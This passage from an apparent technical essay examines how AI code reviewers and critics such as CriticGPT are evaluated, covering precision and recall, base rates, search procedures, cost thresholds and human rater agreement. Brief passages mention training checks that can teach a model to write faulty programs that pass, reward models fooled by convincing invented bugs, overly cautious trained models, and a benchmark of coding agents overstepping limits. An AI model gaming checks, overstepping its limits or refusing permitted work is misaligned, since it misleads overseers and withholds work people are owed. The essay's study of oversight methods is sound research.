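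The researchers trained a single model on all the tasks, so that the classifier and the critic would have the same underlying knowledge. They then sampled pairs of answers to the same question and measured three things:

1. The average quality of the answers, without any selection.
2. The quality of the answer that the classifier chose from each pair.
3. The quality of the answer chosen with the help of critiques. The model criticised both answers, people judged which criticisms were valid and how severe they were, and the answer with the less severe problem won.

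Suppose answers average 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the classifier's choices average 5.4, and choices based on critiques average 5.2. The gap between the classifier and the critiques is then 0.2 points, and choosing by critiques gives half the improvement that choosing by classifier does. Both answers in a pair address the same question, so detecting that a question is hard does not improve the classifier's result.

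The classifier did better than the critiques on summaries and on a logic task in which the model had to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. The critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions. On summaries the gap stayed about the same as models grew, which suggests that larger models would not automatically explain more of what they could detect.

Both sides of this comparison, however, measure more than knowledge. A classifier might reject a summary because its style matches that of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without having found the flaw. A critic can guess at a problem and get credit when a person confirms the guess.

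McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap with their classifiers for tampered programs. They added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data and tuned the mixture to get the best classifier they could. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier does not reveal everything a model can detect.

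The 54% does not establish that critics were better than classifiers overall, because the researchers selected cases where the classifier had failed. If two systems each catch 70% of bugs independently, each will catch 70% of the bugs the other misses. A fair comparison would also need the share of the critic's misses that the classifier flagged. The tasks also differ, because a critic can raise several possible problems and get credit if one of them is the inserted bug, while the classifier must give one verdict and makes an error whenever it flags a correct program.

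### Access to the rest of the code

When a model reviews a whole software project, the information it can access can matter as much as its training. Trębacz and colleagues write that most earlier automated reviewers gave the model only a diff (the lines a change adds or removes), sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it may leave out a check in another file that makes a dangerous-looking line safe, or code elsewhere that a seemingly harmless change breaks.

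A December 2025 report compared OpenAI's AI code reviewers with different levels of access and training. People judged the reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could open the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which had dedicated training for code review, improved on this further and was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments.

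Without the middle condition, OpenAI would have compared GPT-5 given only the diff with GPT-5-Codex given the whole repository, and the benefit of access would have looked like a benefit of training. The middle condition gave GPT-5 both the repository and the ability to run code, so we can't tell how much each contributed. GPT-5-Codex also learned to write code as well as review it, and some of its advantage may come from that.

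The same problem affects a later comparison, in which GPT-5.1-Codex had better precision and recall than GPT-5 with repository access and special scaffolding (the supporting software that organises a model's work). Both systems had equal access, so access doesn't explain the gain, but the difference in model generation still could.

More access does not guarantee better reviews. In *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, Klicius describes a case at GitHub in which improved tools initially made reviews worse. An evaluator should therefore test a baseline with and without the extra tools before assuming that it is stronger with them.

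### Equal budgets

Reviewers with the same access can still use different amounts of computing. Trębacz and colleagues varied how many tokens (pieces of text) GPT-5.1-Codex could use for a review and measured its recall on known problems in OpenAI's own code. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged these problems, and people had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that a model had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Allowing more tokens mainly reduced false alarms and improved calibration (how well the reviewer's confidence matched its accuracy).

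Cutting the budget hurt the reviewer's performance more on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and at every budget the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code. A critic that seems to need little computing on human code may therefore need more to check code written by models.

Trębacz and colleagues point out that their test set contains only issues that people had already identified. If a reviewer used extra time to find a new issue, the test couldn't show whether the finding was correct without further human checking. The experiment may therefore understate the value of a larger budget. It may also overstate how well low-budget reviews perform, since an earlier AI reviewer had found all of these issues and they may be the sort that such models find easily.

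Compute can also be used for something other than criticism. Saunders and colleagues had a model revise its summaries, either using a critique or directly. For large models, revisions guided by a well-chosen critique seemed better than a single direct revision. But when the model made eight direct revisions and a classifier chose the best, the results were as good as those with critiques and possibly better. Comparing critiques only with a single direct revision would have overstated their value.

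Another alternative is to pay for a stronger model as the author. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* describes a setup in which one of Anthropic's Claude models writes code and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticises it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, GitHub found that adding the critic to Claude Sonnet made up 74.7% of the difference between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. This comparison is useful to a customer who could switch to Opus instead, but we can't work out from the percentage how many more tasks Sonnet solved. The critic would have added about 3 percentage points if Opus had led by 4, but about 15 if Opus had led by 20. The critic also comes from a different model family, and finding out how much that matters would require a test in which Sonnet criticises its own work.

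### One model or several

Running a reviewer more than once is another way to spend a larger budget. The Korean news report *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) explains the reasoning behind GitHub's redesign of its Copilot code reviewer. If one run catches a bug with probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of n runs catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 60%, two runs reach 84% at double the cost, and three reach 94% at triple the cost.

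A real model tends to miss the same kinds of bug each time, so its runs are not independent in this way. Suppose half of all bugs are easy and half are hard, and a run has a 95% chance of catching each easy bug and a 25% chance of catching each hard one. A single run still catches 60% on average, but two runs catch only 72% and three only 79%. GitHub found that repeating the same reviewer helped less after the third run, so it tried combining models from different companies, which may miss different kinds of bug.

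GitHub compared GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and combinations of the two, both on a high reasoning setting. It used its own benchmark, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as built on representative pull requests. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the benchmark covers 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. At a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best setup with both models caught 66.2%.

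This test compares one model with two, so it does not measure the advantage of several reviewers over one. The fixed budget makes it fairer than a test in which the second model doubles the spending. However, as 송 notes, GitHub counted the one-model setups among the possible mixed ones, so the mixed result could not be lower than the one-model result. Only the size of the gap is informative.

Some of that gap could come from trying more setups. Suppose there are four one-model setups and eight mixed ones, all equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of the four will score about 2.1 points too high, and the best of all twelve about 3.3 points too high. Mixing would then appear to add 1.2 points with no real benefit. GitHub's gap of 4.9 points is considerably larger than that, but if GitHub chose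 the winning setups on the same 219 changes it scored them on, a test on fresh pull requests would be more convincing.

Both percentages also count only the bugs caught. Adding reviewers produces more false alarms, which GitHub has two ways of removing. It can show only the findings that enough reviewers report, or it can have another AI reviewer check the findings. That reviewer can open files outside the change.

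송 describes an example from GitHub in which three reviewers examined a change to a product cache, a temporary store of product data. All three noticed that the code gave an expiry time in seconds where the cache expected milliseconds. Two noticed that the cache would keep a product's old name after someone changed it. One warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled that case. If one vote is enough to report a problem, the false alarm is reported. Requiring two votes removes it and keeps both real bugs, while requiring three also removes the bug about old names. An additional reviewer could drop the false alarm after reading the other file, regardless of the vote.

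GitHub used the benchmark and live experiments to design three versions of its product. The costs below are medians per review, and the shares of issues caught are GitHub's estimates, as reported by Pogorelec:

| Version | Reviewers | How their findings are combined | Cost | Issues caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, all GPT-5.6 Luna | Vote | $0.19 | 57% |
| Balanced | Three, all GPT-6.1 Sol | Additional reviewer, GPT-6 Astra | $1.18 | 61% |
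| Max | Eight, from three models | Additional reviewer | $7.90 | 67% |

Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite and catches an estimated ten percentage points more issues. A customer can use these figures to decide whether catching the extra issues is worth the money. They are less useful for explaining the improvement, since the versions differ in their models, number of reviewers and way of combining findings. The code they reviewed may also have differed. GitHub ran its live experiments with Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, but tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

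## Errors caught, errors invented and the length of a critique

GitHub's figures for its three versions give the share of issues caught but not the number of false alarms. A developer who has to read the comments needs to know both.

### Two critiques of one program

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the n highest scores in a list, highest first, and a model writes this:

```python
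def top_scores(scores, n):
    ordered = sorted(scores)
    return ordered[-n:]
```

Python's `sorted` puts the lowest score first, and the last line takes the final n scores. Given the scores 70, 90 and 80 and n = 2, the function returns 80, 90 instead of 90, 80. This wrong order is the reference bug. The program also has an error that nobody has written down, which is that when n is 0, Python treats −0 as 0 and returns the whole list.

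Critique A correctly reports that the scores come out in the wrong order, but it also falsely claims that the function crashes if n is larger than the number of scores. In that case, Python returns all the scores. Critique B correctly points out that the function has no written description and that `ordered` is a vague name, but neither problem matters much.

McAleese and colleagues collected separate ratings because of cases like this one:

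| Measure | What the rater judges | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Does it mention the reference bug? | Yes | No |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it cover every clear and severe problem? | Depends on the n = 0 error | No |
| Hallucinated bug | Does it report at least one problem that does not exist? | Yes | No |
| Nitpick | Does it report at least one real problem that is too small to matter? | No | Yes |
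| Overall helpfulness | How good is it compared with the other critiques? | Probably better | Probably worse |

To score critique-bug inclusion, a rater only has to compare the critique with a written description of the bug. Comprehensiveness is harder to judge, because the rater has to notice the n = 0 error and decide whether it is severe. Overall helpfulness has no formula, so although contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, each had to decide how much a false claim should count against a good catch.

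### Precision and recall

When an evaluator can count errors and comments, recall (R) is the share of real errors that the critic reports, precision (P) is the share of its comments that are correct, and F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R). Critique-bug inclusion and comprehensiveness resemble recall, while hallucinated bugs and nitpicks lower precision.

Critique A reports one of the two errors, and one of its two comments is correct, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. Critique B has a recall of zero. Its precision is 100% if nitpicks count as real errors and zero if they don't, so an evaluator has to decide whether they do before counting.

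F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A critic with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average is 50%. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, even if missed bugs are more harmful than false alarms or the reverse.

Anyone calculating precision needs a judgment on every comment, but a test set with one reference bug per program can confirm only comments about that bug. If a critic reported both errors in `top_scores` and the evaluator accepted only the reference bug, the critic's precision would appear to be 50% even though both reports were correct.

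Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show in *CR-Bench* how far this can distort a score. They tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests with one known bug each. After reading each change once, GPT-5.2 found 27.0% of the bugs with a "precision" of 3.56%, which implies about 47 matches among roughly 1,320 comments. Even if it had found all 174 bugs with one comment each, its precision across the same number of comments would have been only about 13%.

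The researchers therefore added a usefulness rate, the share of comments that either match the known bug or make another valid suggestion. An AI judge put GPT-5.2's rate at 83.6%. Valid suggestions include remarks about style, so some nitpicks count as useful. The share of comments that reported real errors was probably between 3.56% and 83.6%, too wide a range to be much help. The researchers also report a signal-to-noise ratio, the number of useful comments divided by the number of useless ones. This equals U ÷ (1 − U), where U is the usefulness rate, so it adds no new information.

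The later *CR-Bench-v2* drops precision and reports the usefulness rate alongside the share of known defects found. A reviewer can have a high usefulness rate and still miss most known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of them. The usefulness rate also depends heavily on how strict the judge is. When the researchers gave one AI judge stricter instructions, the rate for the same GPT-5.2 comments fell from 81.7% to 38.2%, while the share of known defects found barely changed (26.4% and 25.9%).

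Inserting errors into a text does not show whether the other errors a critic reports are invented, because the original may already contain errors of its own. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research papers with inserted errors, and for this reason it measures only recall.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

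A critic that lists its most likely errors first has to fill a longer critique with weaker guesses. Suppose a program has three real errors and a critic can comment on five different suspected problems. Its first comment has a 90% chance of being right, and the next four have chances of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If these chances are independent, the expected results are:

| Comments made | Correct comments | Precision | Recall | F1 | Chance of at least one false comment |
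|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 80% | 53% | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 60% | 80% | 69% | 91% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 83% | 63% | 99% |

The last column also rises because every comment is another chance to be wrong. Even if every comment were 90% reliable, 34% of a critic's four-comment critiques and 57% of its eight-comment critiques would contain at least one false claim. This matters for the CriticGPT study because contractors rated whether a critique contained any hallucinated bug, not how many. The models' critiques contained hallucinated bugs and nitpicks much more often than human critiques did, but people working alone also made fewer comments, so length may account for part of the difference.

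Yang and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit of extra comments declines. The agents in their CRBugBench test ranked their own comments by severity, and the researchers calculated recall at k, the share of known bugs identified in the first k comments. For bugs that people had caught before merging, Claude Opus 5's recall was 48.3% with one comment, 71.2% with three, 79.6% with five and 86.0% with ten. The later gains are small partly because the average review had only about six comments. The benchmark does not measure how many of the extra comments were wrong.

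Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, measured both errors caught and errors invented. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five inserted errors. In one condition it reviewed each item once. In another it also asked the author questions, which a separate session of the model answered, and then reviewed the item again. The second round raised recall from 53% to 61% but lowered precision from 30% to 20%. On average, the model caught 0.37 more real errors per item and reported 3.24 more false ones. Song suggests that a model asked for new errors will make them up once it has found the easy ones.

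Some of those false findings may have been real errors, because Song counted any finding that didn't match an inserted error as false. Repeated reports of the same error also lowered precision. But excluding repeats, Song's average counts still imply that precision fell from about 34% to 26%, so repetition explains only part of the decline.

Other experiments with second passes had mixed results. When Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search for bugs it had missed, its recall rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, but its usefulness rate fell from 83.6% to 66.1%. In *CR-Bench-v2*, with the same model and the same AI judge, a similar second pass raised the usefulness rate from 81.7% to 89.5%. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that F1 improved when a model merged several independent reviews into one. Merging lets the model remove repeated and weak findings, whereas Song's second round mainly prompted for more findings.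 A second pass therefore doesn't necessarily make a review noisier, but evaluators need to check whether it has.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues developed CriticGPT's search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to adjust the length of critiques without retraining the model. The procedure relies on the quotation that comes before each comment.

1. The search program begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation. The critic then has to quote a passage and comment on it. It writes four alternative continuations, each of which may go on to further comments.
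2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ends each critique, along with any final paragraph that contains no quotation. It adds the opening marker again, which forces the critic to make at least one more comment. The critic writes four continuations of each critique, making eight, and the program keeps the best two.
4. The program repeats the third step until it has completed four rounds. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.
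5. The program chooses among all 28, including the short ones from early rounds. It picks the candidate with the highest value of reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose the candidates are a critique with two comments and a reward score of 1.0, one with four comments and a score of 0.7, and one with six comments and a score of 0.1. Without a length bonus, the program chooses the shortest. With a bonus of 0.2 per comment, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, so it chooses the critique with four comments. With a bonus of 0.4 per comment, the totals are 1.8, 2.3 and 2.5, so it chooses the longest.

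McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, and CriticGPT wrote an average of two, three, four or five comments, depending on the value. Their main results use the value that led to an average of four.

The researchers report that the search made critiques longer and more comprehensive while reducing the rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. This is possible because the critic proposes many more comments than the final critique contains, and the reward model can reject the weak ones. However, the reward model learned from people's ratings, so an invented bug convincing enough to fool those raters may score highly and survive the search.

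### Comparing critics along a curve

Each value of the length bonus gives a different combination of comprehensiveness and false or trivial claims. Plotting these combinations produces a trade-off curve, called a precision-recall curve when the axes are precision and recall. Changing the bonus only moves a critic along its curve, whereas a better critic makes fewer false or trivial claims at the same level of comprehensiveness. Developers of newer reviewers can move them along the curve by changing their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues used instructions that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

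Comparing two critics at only one critique length each can be misleading. Suppose critic A has 60% recall and 70% precision, while critic B has 75% recall and 50% precision. B finds more of the bugs, but these figures don't show which critic would be more precise at the same recall. If A wrote longer critiques, it might reach 75% recall with 60% precision, which would make it better than B at that recall. Its precision might instead fall to 40%, which would make it worse.

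In Yang and colleagues' results, for example, Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 found almost the same share of the bugs caught before merging with one comment each, 48.3% and 47.8%. With up to ten comments, the figures were 86.0% and 65.7%. But Sonnet wrote fewer than three comments on average and Opus nearly six, so we don't know how many more bugs Sonnet would have found if it had written more.

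The researchers did ask some other models for more comprehensive reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2.7 comments to 3.9, and its recall within ten comments rose from 66.6% to 74.2%. Opus 5 went from 5.8 comments to 9.3, but its recall rose only 1.2 percentage points. Part of the original difference in recall between these two models therefore came from how many comments they wrote by default.

Current reviewers balance precision and recall very differently. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall for its own reviewer, depending on the underlying model. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, had higher recall (23–29%) but only 7–8% precision. OpenCodeReview's developers ran this comparison, and their system had the highest F1. A team especially concerned about missing bugs might still prefer Claude Code, despite having to read about 12 unmatched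 comments for every matched one. To compare the systems properly, the evaluators would also need to tell Claude Code to report only its surest findings, then measure its recall.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily have a better curve. In the *PROBE* test, no agent found more than 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Paina and colleagues conclude that stronger models and more reasoning effort mostly produced more findings rather than better ones.

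### When a comment is worth making

A team that knows the trade-off still has to decide which point on the curve it wants. Trębacz and colleagues propose comparing the expected benefit of a comment with its expected cost:

Expected benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the chance that the comment is right, the expected benefit in minutes is:

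60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

This is positive when p is greater than 15/70, or about 21%. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 8.

The threshold applies to each comment separately. In the earlier example with five comments, the expected benefits are 48, 34, 20, 6 and −8 minutes, so the critic should stop after four. Its average precision with all five comments would be 50%, far above the threshold, but the last one would still waste time. F1 was highest with three comments, so a critic that maximized F1 would leave out the fourth, even though it was worth making.

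The threshold falls as the bug gets more severe. If fixing it early saves 10 minutes, the comment has to be right more than 75% of the time. If it saves ten hours, a chance of about 2.5% is enough. Even a correct comment can have negative value. If a comment takes five minutes to check and points out a typing error that would have wasted one minute of someone's time, it loses four minutes overall. Trębacz and colleagues give the similar example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

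In practice, the harm from a false alarm probably depends on how many others developers have seen. Developers who keep finding false alarms may stop reading the comments and miss the correct ones too. For this reason, OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its deployed reviewer in exchange for more reliable comments.

### The effect of how common errors are

Precision also depends on how often the code is faulty. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty snippets and 20% of sound ones, and it reviews 1,000 snippets:

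| | Half are faulty | One in twenty is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty snippets flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Sound snippets flagged | 100 of 500 | 190 of 950 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 40 of 230 (about 17%) |

The critic is equally good at telling faulty code from sound code in both cases, and its recall is 80% in both. Its precision falls because there are many more sound snippets to flag by mistake. With the costs used above, a flag saves about 41 minutes on average when half the snippets are faulty but loses about 3 minutes when one in twenty is. Statisticians call the share of faulty items the base rate. If b is the base rate, r is the share of faulty items flagged and f is the share of sound items flagged, then:

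Precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

A test set in which half the programs are faulty can make a critic look far more precise than it will be in use, if faults are rarer there. When one program in twenty is faulty, a critic that catches 80% of the faulty ones must flag no more than about 4% of the sound ones to reach 50% precision.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows this effect in models that check whether scientific citations are invented. If 2% of the citations are invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, or 24 false alarms for each invented citation it catches. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag an invented citation as a genuine one.

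If r and f stay the same, the critic with the higher ratio of r to f is more precise at any base rate. But f can vary with how people use the model. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. To predict precision in use, an evaluator should therefore test the critic with the prompt that developers will use, on code with a realistic share of errors.

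### Why training checks and reviewers need different balances

Developers of coding models also use automated checks during training to decide which programs to reward. Trębacz and colleagues write that these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and can be over-sensitive. No one has to read each false alarm during training, and the check may have extra information about the task. For a tool that reviews code for developers, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every mistake, because each false alarm wastes someone's time and reduces their trust in the tool. The tool also often has to work out what the programmer intended.

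*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in such checks, gives a simple model of how these errors affect training. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. If the check wrongly rejects a fraction *a* of correct programs and wrongly passes a fraction *m* of faulty ones, correct programs earn 1 − *a* on average and faulty ones earn *m*. The difference, 1 − *a* − *m*, determines how strongly training favours correct programs.

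Consider two checks:

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs caught | 95% | 70% |
| Correct programs rejected | 30% | 5% |
| Strength of the training signal | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Precision if one program in twenty is faulty | About 14% | About 42% |

Under this model, the two checks are equally useful for training. With the figures used earlier, however, developers would save time with the lenient check and lose time with the strict one.

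The model does not account for OpenAI's preference for over-sensitive checks in training, since it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A possible reason is its assumption that mistakes depend only on whether a program is correct. A check may repeatedly pass the same kind of faulty program, and training can teach the AI being trained to write more of them. False alarms can also follow a pattern. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an AI trained too hard to satisfy a check may become overly cautious or adopt an odd style, and they recommend training the developers' reviewer separately.

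People would read CriticGPT's critiques while producing judgements for training. A false alarm could waste a grader's time or lead to a wrong label, and a missed bug could lead to a reward for faulty code. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between false alarms and missed bugs would be best. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of training judgements at each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

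## Human ratings as the ground truth

Precision, recall and preference all depend on someone deciding which comments are right. In the CriticGPT study, the raters were paid contractors from the same pool as the people who wrote the human critiques.

### From a form to a score

For each program, the form showed a contractor a description of the known bug and four critiques, but not who or what had written the critiques. On the seven-point scale for critique-bug inclusion, 1 meant the critique definitely missed the bug, 7 meant it definitely included it, and 4 meant the rater was unsure. The questions about missed problems, nitpicks and hallucinated bugs used similar scales. Contractors also rated how concise each critique was, and they had to explain their ratings.

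A more experienced reviewer checked a random selection of tasks. The median share checked per contractor was 14%, so most tasks had no second check.

Nobody rated their own critique in the evaluation. McAleese and colleagues had seen in the training data that contractors typically rated critiques made from their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive. Self-rating in the evaluation would probably have raised the scores of the human critiques and made CriticGPT's lead look smaller.

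Raters may be able to guess the source even if the form hides it. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) took 280 requests for code review from a public website. Four judges ranked a review by ChatGPT 3.5 against the three human reviews with the most votes, with names hidden and the order randomized. They ranked ChatGPT's reviews significantly higher than the human ones, including those that the people asking for help had accepted.

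ChatGPT's reviews were more polished than the human ones. The researchers told the judges to ignore style but could not rule out that it had influenced them. They suggest having an AI polish the human reviews too, then checking that judges cannot tell them from ChatGPT's. CriticGPT's critiques may also have been recognisable, since they contained more comments than the human ones.

### Why raters compare critiques of the same program

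Some raters are stricter than others, and some programs are harder to review. Here are two raters' overall scores for critiques by critics A and B:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater, first program | 3 | 4 |
| Lenient rater, second program | 6 | 7 |

Both raters prefer B. But if the evaluator had only the lenient rater's score for A and the strict rater's score for B, A would appear to lead 6 to 4.

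McAleese and colleagues compared scores only when the same person had given them in the same task, because ratings are more consistent under those conditions. The preference rate is the share of these comparisons in which one critic's critique scores higher than the other's. The researchers also combined the comparisons into Elo scores, which place all the critics on one scale.

This method discards information about how good each critique is. A critique that scores 2 out of 7 for comprehensiveness beats one that scores 1, although both leave out serious problems. Similarly, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' 62.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many of CriticGPT's critiques were good.

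### How often CriticGPT's raters agreed

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on critiques that more than one contractor had rated. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. This is unsurprising, since only the first question comes with a written description to check against.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Agreement was especially low on ordinary ChatGPT answers that had received low ratings but had no carefully written bug description. It was significantly higher on programs with inserted bugs and reference descriptions of those bugs.

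The way the researchers handled ties probably lowered these agreement rates. When a rater gave two critiques equal scores, the researchers picked a preference at random, so two raters who both considered the critiques equally good would appear to disagree half the time. If ties affected 30% of pairs and raters agreed on 80% of the rest, the measured agreement would be 71%.

A preference rate can still be informative when raters often disagree. Suppose critic A's critique is better in 70% of pairs, and each rater independently picks the better critique 80% of the time. Two raters agree on only 68% of pairs. The measured preference for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, so random mistakes shrink A's measured lead but do not reverse it.

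Mistakes that raters share are more dangerous than independent ones. If most raters favour long critiques regardless of content, they will agree more often, and a critic that writes long critiques will rank higher than it should. High agreement shows that raters apply similar standards, but those standards may still be poor.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

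κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each picked answers at random while using each answer as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

In this invented example, two raters answer two questions about 100 critiques:

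| | Does it contain a nitpick? | Does it contain a hallucinated bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Each rater reports nitpicks half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Each reports hallucinated bugs 15% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5%. The lower kappa for hallucinated bugs reflects a real difference, since the second rater agrees with only 5 of the first rater's 15 reports, compared with 40 of 50 for nitpicks.

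When a category is very rare, kappa can be close to zero or even negative although the raters agree on almost every item. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, explains that chance agreement is then close to 100%, so a few disagreements about the rare cases are enough to lower kappa this much.

A study of scientific peer review shows how far raw agreement and kappa can diverge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 908 of the criticisms, a second scientist gave an independent rating. The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28.

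Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%, which would result if each scientist accepted about 89% of the criticisms. In that case, when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only a little more than a third of the time. This is a serious problem for measuring how often a critic invents errors, because the result depends on identifying which criticisms are wrong.

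Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which defines chance agreement on a yes-or-no question as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. With q at 89%, chance agreement is about 20%, and AC1 is 0.82. By the usual verbal labels, the same ratings show "fair" agreement under kappa and "almost perfect" agreement under AC1. AC1 is high because the scientists agreed that most criticisms were correct. They rarely agreed on which ones were wrong, which is why kappa is low, and this disagreement matters more for estimating false alarms.

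The scientists disagreed about significance even in the raw figures, choosing the same one of three levels for only 59.9% of the criticisms that reached this question.

On a seven-point scale, ordinary kappa penalizes scores of 6 and 7 as heavily as scores of 1 and 7. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), which rates code review comments on ten-point scales, also uses quadratic weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference. With this weighting, a one-point difference on a seven-point scale receives 1/36 of the maximum penalty. Weighting can raise kappa substantially, so readers need to know which version an evaluator used.

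### How far experts agree about code reviews

Experienced programmers also disagree about review comments. For *CR-Bench-v2*, two software engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments by GPT-5.2 as identifying the known bug, making another valid suggestion or being noise. Pairs of these experts chose the same label for 48% to 75% of the comments. With only 60 comments, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the disagreement was clearly substantial.

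The experts had a description of the known bug, but they could not use it to judge whether comments about anything else were useful. One comment warned that some of the new code would fail on Python versions older than 2.7, if the project still supported them. A rater labelled it noise. The conditional warning was correct, but a rater has to know which versions the project supports to decide whether it is useful.

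Ratings also depend on which version of the code the rater sees. A pull request's full record includes changes made after the review, so a rater who looks only at the final code could mistake a useful comment for a false alarm because the author may already have fixed the problem. For *CodeReviewBench*, people judged 150 comments from 11 review tools and found that 91 (60.7%) identified real issues at the time of the review, though only 36 of those received an unqualified yes.

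Agreement figures can also depend on which comments people judge. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studies reviews of instruction files for coding agents. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.63 on whether a comment was relevant to these files, but this figure covers only the harder cases, because fixed rules had already decided 91.8% of them. On the type of concern a comment raised, kappa averaged 0.72 and was lower for a few categories that required more judgement.

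Some disagreement disappears when raters take more time. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had up to six people rate 52 critiques of arguments, mostly about philosophy and related subjects. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only if the substance of the discussion persuaded them, not just because others disagreed.

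The raters resolved most of their large disagreements through discussion. Many had arisen because raters read a position or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail. Before the discussion, the main rater double-checked her scores, which reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077 on the researchers' measure. A second look may therefore remove many mistakes without a meeting, though she could also consult AI ratings during this check, which she found added little.

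### What a reference bug adds and what it hides

A reference bug gives every rater the same material to check against, which helps in other kinds of evaluation too. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters examined 150 automated checks of whether coding agents follow a project's rules. They agreed 99.3% of the time on whether a check expressed the right rule, because they could compare it with a quotation from the project's documents. Most of their disagreements were about when a rule should apply.

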